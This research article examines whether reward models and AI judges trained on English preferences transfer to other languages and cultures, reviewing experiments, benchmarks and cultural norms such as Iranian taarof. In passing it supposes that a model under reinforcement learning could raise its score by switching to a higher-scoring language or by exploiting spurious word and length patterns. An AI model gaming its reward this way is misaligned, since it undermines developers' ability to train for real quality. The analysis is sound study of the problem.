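# Is a good AI answer equally good in every language? Culture-specific content and the reuse of reward models and human judgements

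## What does it mean for a good answer to be good in every language?

A large language model first learns from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Much of the further training that makes it a useful assistant relies on people or other AI models comparing answers and recording which is better. Developers commonly collect these judgements in English, because collecting them again for every language is expensive, and reuse them for models that answer in Spanish, Hindi or Japanese. This practice assumes that an answer's quality stays the same when the language changes, which is more plausible for an explanation of a sorting algorithm than for advice on how to behave at someone's dinner table.

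### How judgements become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second.

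The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person judged better. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, not correct, so a model can still learn something from two wrong answers. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss.

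A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. It is typically a language model with an altered final layer, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

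The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves every probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". This matters across languages because training rarely if ever compares a Spanish answer with an English one. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, normally in the same language. Spanish scores may still end up close to English scores, since one network produces both, but the training objective doesn't require it.

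Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n, they sample n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning they do change it. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)) \,\big]$$

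where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from that copy. Without such a price, the model could wander off towards odd text that happens to score well.

An AI judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model with a written instruction to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Developers use AI judges to test models and to produce preference pairs in place of people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. If that is right, an AI judge that misjudges what is polite in Hindi will tend to repeat the same mistake, and collecting more of its labels won't average it out. The mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest commercial models is not public.

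### The assumption and its parts

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, proposed training a reward model on judgements in one language (the source language) and applying it unchanged to answers in another (the target language). They assume that quality carries over between languages; their example is that "good English generations are still good when translated into Spanish". They also assume that the reward model can handle the target language, an ability it can inherit from a base model trained on text in many languages.

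In a footnote, Wu and colleagues call the premise about quality "a weak assumption", meaning one that requires little, but they make an exception for tasks and individual prompts where culture-specific factors might lead people to judge differently. They say more directly in the limitations paragraph that the assumption "does not always hold" and that they would expect weaker transfer in culture-specific cases. These exceptions limit the scope of reuse, which their experiments on summaries and open-ended dialogue mostly supported.

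The idea that a good answer is good in every language bundles together three claims:

- A model answers equally well whichever language the user writes in.
- Readers in each place rank the same answers in the same order.
- A reward model or AI judge gives the same verdict on the same answers in each language.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A model may write clumsy Swahili even though readers in Kenya and Britain agree on what makes a good answer and the scorer correctly gives the clumsy one a low score. Readers may disagree about answers that are fluent in both languages. Or readers may agree, but the scorer may have been trained on too little Swahili to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

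Averages can hide such failures. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 60% of questions right in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. It performs equally well in both languages, but its consistency is low. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every question in both languages is perfectly consistent but scores zero. Likewise, a reward model can pick the preferred answer equally often in English and Korean, yet make different choices in the two languages for many individual pairs.

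"Still good" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the better of two answers remains the better one, or that an answer keeps its absolute level of quality. To separate the two, let $a$ and $b$ be answers to a prompt $x$ in the source language, and let $x'$, $a'$ and $b'$ be faithful translations into the target language. Write $q_s$ for quality as source-language readers judge it and $q_t$ for quality as target-language readers judge it. The weaker form, same ranking, is

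$$q_s(x, a) > q_s(x, b) \iff q_t(x', a') > q_t(x', b')$$

for every pair of answers. The stronger form, same score, is

$$q_s(x, a) = q_t(x', a')$$

for every answer. Same score guarantees same ranking, but the reverse does not hold. Putting the reward model's scores in place of $q_s$ and $q_t$ gives the matching claims about the scorer.

### Two invented examples

In a made-up example, an English reward model scores answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.0. Someone then translates the prompt and both answers into another language, and the same model scores both answers 1.5 points higher.

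| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Score of B | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Answers above a cut-off of 1.8 | A | A and B |

The ranking of the answers stays the same across the languages, but their scores do not. The shift is harmless for best-of-n, which still picks A. It is also harmless for reinforcement learning if every answer to a prompt gets the same extra 1.5 points, because the bonus then gives the model no reason to change what it writes. But if the model can choose its language, it can get the bonus by switching to the one with higher scores.

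A developer who keeps only answers scoring above a cut-off of 1.8 as training material would reject B in English but keep it in the other language. Pooling answers across languages causes a similar problem. Lambert distinguishes choosing the best answer to each prompt from choosing the highest-scoring answers in a whole collection, and the second method compares scores across prompts. If the four scored answers above were pooled and the top two kept, both would come from the other language, and the weak answer B, at 2.5, would displace the good English answer, at 2.0. Average scores are also misleading, since they are 1.5 in English and 3.0 in the other language for identical content.

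Same ranking is also incomplete, because it doesn't require preferences to be equally strong across languages. If the translated answers had scored 3.5 and 3.3, A would still have ranked first, but the probability of A being preferred would have been only 0.55. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting could easily outweigh such a small advantage.

Some methods avoid most of these problems by design. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) have a model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language and score them with a reward model whose preference training was entirely in English. They pair the top answer with the one whose score is nearest to two standard deviations below the average, and train on that pair. Adding a constant to every Danish score, or doubling them all, would not change which two answers are selected. They therefore hypothesize that "consistent within-language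 ranking suffices despite cross-lingual miscalibration." They also checked that pooling languages did not lead the method to always choose English answers and reject the rest.

All of this still assumes that A is the better answer for readers of the other language. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a project to test whether AI answers read like a native speaker's, includes a prompt about how to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. A version that names no country might get two different answers. Answer A advises asking the host directly, with a compliment and a thank-you. Answer B advises praising the food, waiting for an offer, declining once and accepting when the host insists. English-speaking readers might prefer A, while readers of the other language might prefer B.

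Readers in different languages now rank the answers differently, but the reward model behaves exactly as before. It scores A at 3.5 and B at 2.5, so best-of-n returns A, which is the wrong choice precisely because the model scores consistently across languages. Better translation would not help, and neither would recalibrating the scores, since A beats B under any constant shift. Only judgements from local readers would expose the error.

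The custom in the example has a real counterpart in *taarof*, the Iranian system of ritual politeness, which Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) studied in *We Politely Insist*. In one of their scenarios, a boss offers an employee coffee, and the employee should decline before accepting. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the answers from Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, as polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Common failures included making a direct request and accepting an offer without first refusing it. The percentages show that general politeness is a poor proxy for the local norm, but they do not show how a reward model would rank such answers, because a politeness classifier is not a reward model.

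An English-speaking reader who was told in the prompt that the dinner is in Tehran, and who knew something about Iranian manners, might well choose B too. The preference reverses because the question leaves out the setting and each reader assumes a familiar one.

### Culture, language and language variety

Unstated settings are one of several ways culture enters language. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) treats culture as roughly the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others, and sorts its influence on language use into four categories.

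Linguistic form and style is how people express things. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, whereas English speakers would find that rude and use a question instead. Common ground is the knowledge and categories that a group takes for granted. A Danish *kop* might be a cup or a mug in English, so a translator who cannot see the object has to guess. Aboutness is what people care to discuss. Researchers who build software to detect favourable and unfavourable opinions have long used beer reviews, which mean little where nobody drinks beer. Objectives and values are what people strive for and what they consider right or wrong. Where religion forbids alcohol, the same beer review may be offensive as well as irrelevant.

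The headings overlap, as Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge. Levels of formality in Japanese, for example, are a matter of style but also reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society. Still, the headings point to different problems for reusing judgements. Style and values can reverse a ranking, as with the second helping. Differences in aboutness affect the prompts before any ranking takes place, because a translated set of English questions may leave out what people elsewhere ask. Gaps in common ground cast doubt on the formulas' assumption that $a'$ is the same answer as $a$. A sentence about eating "a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE" is easy to translate word for word, but readers who don't know German doughnuts, bakeries and trains won't understand it. A translator can localise it by substituting a familiar snack and a familiar railway, but then readers in the two places are judging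 different texts, and an old judgement may not carry over.

None of this matches language boundaries exactly. German has slightly different standard forms in Austria and Germany, and the Spanish of Argentina differs considerably in grammar from that of Spain. Conversely, Hershcovich and colleagues cite the Nordic countries as sharing a fairly homogeneous culture across several languages. A language variety, meaning a language as people use it in one place, is a finer and often more useful unit. Whitehouse and colleagues work with 47 varieties, including Australian, British, Indian and US English and the Spanish of both Spain and Mexico, and recruit annotators from the region where people speak each one. Even a variety only approximates a culture, since people who speak the same variety can differ in religion, class or age.

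The subscripts in $q_s$ and $q_t$ therefore have to stand for groups of readers, not just languages. If the prompt's language is the only clue, a model has to guess which group it is addressing, and it may still guess from the language when the user's background is given. Resck and colleagues describe a user identified as British in their profile. Asked the same question about literature, a model answers with Shakespeare when the prompt is in English and with Cervantes when it is in Spanish. Resck and colleagues count this switch as a failure to follow instructions, though adapting to the prompt's language is often sensible when nothing else is known about the user.

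## Can a reward model trained in one language improve answers in another?

The most direct test of the assumption is to train a reward model on judgements in one language, use it to choose or steer answers in another, and see whether readers prefer the results. On the whole they do. But most of the experiments used tasks with little local content, and several took their judgements from English on both sides of the comparison. They are therefore better evidence about whether a reward model works across languages than about whether readers of different languages agree on what makes a good answer.

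### Summaries in six languages, dialogue in three

Wu and colleagues used two collections of human judgements. Seahorse contains documents and summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with ratings for each summary. OpenAssistant contains chat transcripts in which people picked the better of two replies. The study used only its English, Spanish and Russian transcripts, the languages with the most data. In both collections, people judged each text in its own language, which makes this a better test than most later ones.

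They first trained a baseline model for each language on example outputs for the task. Then they trained a reward model for each language and paired every reward model with every baseline, so a Turkish reward model, for instance, would choose among German summaries. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt for best-of-n. They also tried reinforcement learning on both tasks. It barely worked for dialogue, as OpenAssistant's developers had also found, so the dialogue results come mainly from best-of-n.

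The win rate measures how often a judge prefers the steered answer to the baseline's, so 50% means no improvement. Two large models, PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, judged all the language combinations. Native or advanced speakers judged only the English and Spanish answers, comparing 100 pairs per combination for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning.

The human judges preferred the steered answers, at least slightly, in every combination. Summaries steered by a reward model from another language won between 51.9% and 67.4% of the time. The highest win rate, 71.4%, was in dialogue, where a Spanish reward model chose among English replies. Developers usually need the opposite, and Spanish replies chosen by an English reward model won only 52.0% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result is consistent with no improvement at all. Even replies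 chosen by the native Spanish reward model won only 56.4% of the time. The human evidence is therefore fairly good for summaries but very weak for Spanish dialogue.

The AI judges' verdicts on best-of-n summaries show how well English does as a source language:

| Language of the summaries | Native reward model (PaLM 2-L) | English reward model (PaLM 2-L) | Native reward model (GPT-4) | English reward model (GPT-4) |
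|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 62.1% |

According to both judges, the English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages. Reward models trained in other languages did less well, and PaLM 2-L judged that the Russian and Vietnamese ones made German and English summaries slightly worse than the baseline. The average win rate across all 30 cross-language combinations was 58.8%, practically the same as the 58.7% average for the six native reward models.

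### Why would a foreign reward model beat a native one?

Wu and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest over-fitting as the cause. A reward model trained on Spanish judgements may pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain Spanish words. A model writing Spanish can then raise its score by using those words more often, without improving its answers. If the reward model learned to give higher scores for certain German words instead, a model writing Spanish will seldom use them.

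To check, they had each of the six summary reward models score texts in all six languages, then tried to predict the scores from word counts alone. The better word counts predict the scores, the more the reward model is behaving like a list of good and bad words. The share of variation in scores that word counts explained (R²) was 0.65 when a reward model scored its own language and 0.63 when it scored another. The difference is in the predicted direction but is too small to add much support.

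Another of their observations fits the explanation better. Foreign reward models beat native ones much less often when the evaluator was a reward model trained on the target language. Such an evaluator would share the native model's quirks and reward them.

English may also lead because it had more data. The English summary reward model was trained on about 14,000 rated summaries, and each of the others on fewer than 9,000. The extra data can't explain everything, because after reinforcement learning, human judges of English summaries preferred the results of four of the five non-English reward models to those of the English one. But these differences were all under five points, with a margin of error of about six on each figure.

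Attempts to predict which languages would transfer well mostly failed. Neither the amount of training data nor a language's frequency in the base model's training text matched the ranking of source languages. No feature of grammar or sound was statistically significant after correction for the number tested. Vietnamese, which is unrelated to English, was the most helpful source for English summaries under reinforcement learning. Even a reward model's accuracy on held-out judgements in the target language was a poor predictor of how much it would improve answers in that language. The only useful pattern was that a source language that worked well for one target usually worked well for others, especially with best-of-n. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend English as a reasonable default.

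That accuracy was also modest. The English dialogue reward model picked the preferred Spanish reply 68.4% of the time, and a rule based only on length did so 68.1% of the time. The reward models picked the same reply as the length rule in 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected if their choices were unrelated. So part of what transfers may be a preference about length, which requires no knowledge of Spanish.

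### How much disagreement could these results hide?

People agreed with each other only 63% of the time on the English summaries and 67% on the Spanish ones. The AI judges agreed with people about as often, 62% to 69% of the time on summaries. Wu and colleagues reasonably take this as support for using AI judges, but the low agreement also limits what any of the judges could detect.

A simplified calculation shows how disagreement between raters limits win rates. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each rater independently recognises it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 65% of the time, $p$ is about 0.77. A system that always produced the better answer would then win only about 77% of comparisons, so a win rate in the sixties is closer to the maximum than it seems.

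Suppose one prompt in ten is culture-specific and the foreign reward model gets every one of those backwards. The win rate would fall from 77% to 72%. The human evaluation has a margin of error of six to ten points, so it could easily miss a reversal on this scale.

The tasks made such reversals unlikely. Raters judge a summary mostly by whether it is clear and faithful to a document, and those standards vary less from place to place than standards for advice on manners. All six languages also have plenty of training text. The baseline was easy to beat because it had no training on preferences. Beating it shows that a reward model from another language is better than none, which is useful to know when local judgements are missing, but such a model can still handle local questions badly.

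### Is it better to translate the training data?

Developers who have only English judgements could instead translate them and train a separate reward model for each language. Wu and colleagues tried this with Google Translate. Across the 30 combinations, the translated approach had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for direct transfer.

Most of that small gap comes from the results with English as the source language, where direct transfer averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%. Across the other five source languages, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Direct transfer also takes fewer resources, since one reward model serves every language.

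They found translation riskier at an earlier stage, when the model learns the task from example outputs. Replacing the target-language examples with translated ones made the summaries substantially worse, and best-of-n could not fix this because it can only choose among answers the model already writes. Much of the loss came from differences in style between the datasets, such as news reports in one language and how-to articles in another, rather than from bad translation.

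Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared the two approaches on a larger set of about 86,000 English preference pairs. They machine-translated the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and trained a reward model on each version, using two small multilingual models from 2024 as starting points. Their test was a translation of RewardBench, a standard English benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the preferred of two answers. The English-trained reward models had the higher pairwise accuracy every time:

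| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated data | Llama 3.2 3B, English data | Qwen 2.5 3B, translated data | Qwen 2.5 3B, English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

These averages cover four categories, and in Chinese the better training language depends on the category. On reasoning, which is largely code and mathematics, English-trained reward models scored higher than Chinese-trained ones, by 26.7 points for Llama and 16.9 for Qwen. On ordinary chat they scored lower, by 14.0 and 11.1 points. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained reward models would have had the higher average. Tone and local expectations have the most room to matter in chat, so this is an awkward exception to the claim that English is a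 *lingua franca* for reward models.

Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to how training changes the base model. They fed the same passages in five languages through each reward model and compared the resulting internal vectors. Training on English pairs changed the spread of these vectors least, while training on Korean pairs brought them closest together. They argue that the base model already represents many languages well, and that training on English disturbs these representations less. Another possible cause is that machine translation garbled some of the code and mathematics in the other training sets.

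The "target-language" reward models in this comparison were trained on translated English preferences, and the test's reference labels also came from English. The experiment therefore compares two ways of applying English judgements to Korean. It does not show how well a reward model trained on Korean speakers' judgements would have done.

They then used the reward models to train a larger Qwen model on its own best- and worst-scoring answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 percentage points. The English reward model did at least as well as the translated ones, tying with the translated model in Chinese. An AI judge decided these comparisons.

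### Making the reward model ignore the language

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) found that a reward model trained on English data was less accurate in three other languages than reward models trained on translated data. They used Reddit questions and answers from forums on legal advice, science and simple explanations, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Averaged over the forums, a reward model trained on the English originals had a pairwise accuracy of 61% in Korean and 63% in Thai and Chinese. Training on the translated pairs gave 66% in all three. The difference from Hong and colleagues' results may be because Google trained the base model, Gemma 2B, mostly on English text, so it had less knowledge of other languages to preserve.

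Their method closes the gap without any labels in the target language. It adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to measure how far apart the English and Korean texts lie in the model's internal representation. Training alternates between improving the critic and adjusting the model to shrink the distance the critic measures, while the reward output learns from the English preference pairs. This raised accuracy to 66% in each language, level with training on translated pairs.

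A theorem motivates the design. If $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the reward model's errors in the source and target language, then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the distance between the two languages' data and $K$ limits how sharply the reward model's scores can change. Making both terms on the right small guarantees a small error in the target language.

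But the theorem measures both errors against a single true reward function, so it assumes that $q_s$ and $q_t$, in the previous section's notation, are the same. If Korean readers rank some answers differently, the guarantee does not cover the error by their standards, and aligning the two languages could even remove the information a reward model would need to distinguish such cases. For example, the labels for the legal-advice questions came with the English originals, and an answer that suits an English-speaking Reddit user may be wrong under Korean law however well it is translated.

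### Scoring every answer against the English question

A reward model can also score an answer that is in a different language from the prompt. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored Spanish, Russian, German and French answers against the English version of each prompt.

They had no separate reward model. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a reward model. Such training leaves an implicit reward behind:

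$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model after preference training and $\pi_0$ is the model before it. An answer scores highly if the training made it more likely. To score a Spanish answer, the researchers set $x$ to the English prompt with an added instruction to reply only in Spanish, and subtracted a penalty for length. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. They trained the model on these pairs and repeated the process once.

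They compared four ways of scoring answers with GPT-4o's choices, using 100 pairs of answers per language. Averaged over the four languages other than English, scoring against the English prompt agreed with GPT-4o 65% of the time, compared with 56% for scoring against the prompt in the answer's own language. A conventional reward model, trained on votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, agreed 62% of the time. Translating the answers into English before scoring them gave 47% agreement, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, but the translations came from the language model itself and may have been poor.

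After two rounds, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 13.7% to 26.4% across English and the four other languages. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers roughly halves the gain, with the win rate rising from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

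The technique uses English prompts because the implicit reward learned its preferences from them. That is the wrong approach for the dinner question about a second helping, because the scorer would judge a Persian answer as a reply to an English question, without the original wording that gave the only clue to the setting. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work.

### How much accuracy do reward models lose outside English?

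In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages. They translated RewardBench into each language and kept 2,869 preference pairs per language. Half of these pairs are reasoning problems, and the rest cover chat and safety. The researchers also added a smaller set, for Chinese and German only, to test whether reward models can pick the better of two translations.

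Gureja and colleagues write that they made their translations with the Google Translate API. People then evaluated the output, and the team removed prompts with several translation errors or with content that only makes sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They list the lack of a comparison with human-written translations as a limitation. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, wrongly describes the translations as "fully professionally human-translated" in every language.

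When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker translation system, reward models' scores fell by one to three points. Some of the models' apparent weakness outside English may therefore come from the translations.

The test covered about two dozen models. AI judges lost 3 points on average compared with the English benchmark, and the worst lost 6. Conventional reward models and models scored by their implicit reward both lost more than 8 points on average, and some lost more than 13. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on ordinary chat and by 2 on reasoning. One conventional reward model, URM Llama 3.1 8B, lost almost 21 points on chat. Models generally did best in the languages with the most training data.

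The benchmark assumes that the English label is still right after translation, and the team checked this with native speakers. After corrections, the share of sampled pairs on which annotators agreed with the original label rose from 84% to 94% in Hindi, from 87% to 95% in Indonesian and from 80% to 98% in Spanish. But the team corrected annotators' labels as well as translations. Most of the remaining disagreements involved safety prompts on which an annotator had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the benchmark is meant to test.

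That is reasonable for a benchmark with a fixed safety standard, but it makes the later figures weak evidence that preferences are the same everywhere. The earlier figures are more informative, and they still suggest broad agreement, given how often two English speakers disagree. Gureja and colleagues also show a few cases where an Indonesian speaker preferred the answer labelled as rejected in English, including one about home-made herbal remedies for anxiety. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly test such cultural preferences.

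### Do newer reward models do better?

M-RewardBench recorded the drop from English in models from 2024. The best conventional reward model in that test averaged 76.2% across the 23 languages, and GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, averaged 83.5%. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the English-trained reward model from *CroCo*, and it averaged 88.2%. Most of the improvement probably comes from a stronger multilingual base model and better English data, which supports the view that the earlier models' weak language skills caused much of their drop.

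Their training experiment is also the most recent replication of reward model transfer. They used the reward model to build preference pairs in seven European languages and trained two models on them. With one AI judge, both models beat their untrained versions in all seven languages, with win rates from 53.8% to 58.4% for EuroLLM-9B and from 55.5% to 66.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. With a second judge, EuroLLM's win rates were still above 50% in every language, but the Aya model's were slightly below 50% in Danish and English. On tests with fixed answers, such as reading comprehension, average scores mostly changed by about a point or less.

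The gains extended to Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have far less training text than the languages Wu and colleagues studied. However, all four use the Latin alphabet, and no people judged the answers. The training prompts were also translated from English, and a large share of them involved coding and reasoning.

In the same comparison, the model produced by Yang and colleagues' method scored as much as ten points below EuroLLM-9B on the fixed-answer tests in Spanish. This gap is weak evidence about the method, because that model started from a different, older base.

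Improvements seem to transfer well between languages when correctness does not depend on the reader, even without a learned reward model. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine models by reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles and found that much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others. Results are more mixed for qualities that are harder to check, and training an AI judge only in English failed in Whitehouse and colleagues' test of 47 language varieties.

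*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that English-trained reward models can get evaluation started in another language, but warns that what counts as respectful in Japanese or Korean depends on honorifics and the speakers' relationship. Translated English benchmarks seldom test either, so CARB, a benchmark for reward models' cultural awareness, is a more relevant test of a model's ability to judge respectfulness.

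## Do models answer equally well in every language, on general and on local questions?

Even an ideal reward model cannot help a Swahili speaker much if every candidate answer is poor. Models answer worse in other languages than in English for two reasons. A model may have a weak command of the language, and so misread the question or write a clumsy reply. Or it may know too little about the place the user is asking about.

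Questions in a language are often about the place where it is spoken, so weak language skills are easy to confuse with missing local knowledge. Someone who asks in Yoruba how to register a business probably wants to know about Nigeria. A bad answer could come from weak Yoruba, missing knowledge of Nigerian rules, or both. One check is to ask the same question in English, specifying Nigeria. If the answer is now good, the model had the facts but could not use them in Yoruba. If it is just as bad, better Yoruba alone won't fix it. Asking in Yoruba why ice floats tests the model's Yoruba without requiring knowledge of Nigeria.

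### How far do models fall below their English scores?

Developers mostly test command of a language with translated exams. The usual choice is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, extended it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page in the company's documentation for developers, compares the scores of four current Claude models on this test with what each model scores in English. The table shows how far each one falls short of its English score, as a share of that score, in eight of the 14 other languages on the page:

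| Shortfall in | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| German | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Japanese | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Bengali | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Swahili | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Yoruba | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 13.0% |

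Claude Fable 5.2 comes within one percent of its English score in every language on the page except Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5 loses 13% in Yoruba, so comparing the two models only in English would underestimate how much worse the weaker one is for Yoruba speakers. Small differences in the table mean little because Anthropic left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind a score, which is more than any gap in Claude Fable 5.2's column.

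Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0% across all 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa, but a few languages could still score well below that.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these because each company chooses its own tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5, which it has since replaced, on professional translations of MMLU in 13 languages. The model made only marginal gains over some of OpenAI's existing models and in places did slightly worse, according to *GPT-5*, an article in the language-industry trade publication MultiLingual. Gains over a longer period are larger. GPT-4 already did better in nearly every language than GPT-3.5 had done in English, according to the blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models*. Google reported results for its Gemini 3 models, also since replaced, on Global PIQA, a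 test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages.

Near-parity on MMLU also doesn't guarantee near-parity on other tests. For *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated twelve English tests so that the same items exist in 61 languages. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 2.3 points lower outside English on MMLU. It scored 10.8 points lower on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and 10.4 points lower on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. Translation may account for some of this, since a puzzle about an English pronoun can stop working in a language with different pronouns. But Han and colleagues also found that the gap to English did not reliably shrink as models grew. It began to close only when a model neared its ceiling in English. The newest Claude models are close to that point on MMLU, so their small gaps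 may be partly because the exam has become too easy for them.

### What can a translated exam show?

A translated exam can show that a model understands questions in a language and can use its general knowledge to answer them. If the translation is sound, a low score in Yoruba alongside a high score in English is good evidence that the model is weak in Yoruba.

Translation quality is a problem for lower-resource languages. Reviewers edited 37% of the machine-translated Global-MMLU questions they checked. Singh and colleagues compared models on human and machine translations of the same questions. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, did much better on the machine version. Singh and colleagues suggest that such models were trained largely on machine-translated Yoruba, so the machine-translated questions resemble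 their training data. If so, scores on those questions overstate how well the models would understand ordinary Yoruba written by a person. Sixteen of the 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa, still have only machine translations, and the 94.0% average includes them. All 14 non-English languages in Anthropic's table have professional translations or edits.

Similar accuracy across languages does not guarantee consistent answers. Han and colleagues counted how often a model picked the same option for the same question in two languages. GPT-4o chose a different option than it did in English on about three in ten MMLU questions, although its accuracy differed by barely two percentage points.

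Finally, a model can answer a multiple-choice exam in Yoruba without writing any Yoruba, because it only has to pick an option.

### Correct answers in unnatural language

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) asked whether a group of native speakers could have written a model's texts, taken as a whole. They looked at large collections because a stiff phrase shows a pattern only when it recurs across many answers.

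The researchers took 3,722 topics with popular Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French. They had six small open models from 2024 describe each topic in each language, then compared the descriptions with the Wikipedia texts. Those texts are a reasonable sample of natural writing because native speakers edit them frequently, though they cover only encyclopaedic writing.

Their first measure concerns vocabulary. Let $P$ be the frequencies of words in the human texts, $Q$ the frequencies in the model's texts, and $M$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

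$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

It is zero when both use every word equally often, and it rises as the model overuses some words and neglects others. Two samples of human writing also differ somewhat, so the researchers measured that difference as a baseline. In percent:

| Language | Two human samples | Mistral v0.3 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
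|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1 | 23.3 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| French | 24.3 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Chinese | 25.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 33.3 |

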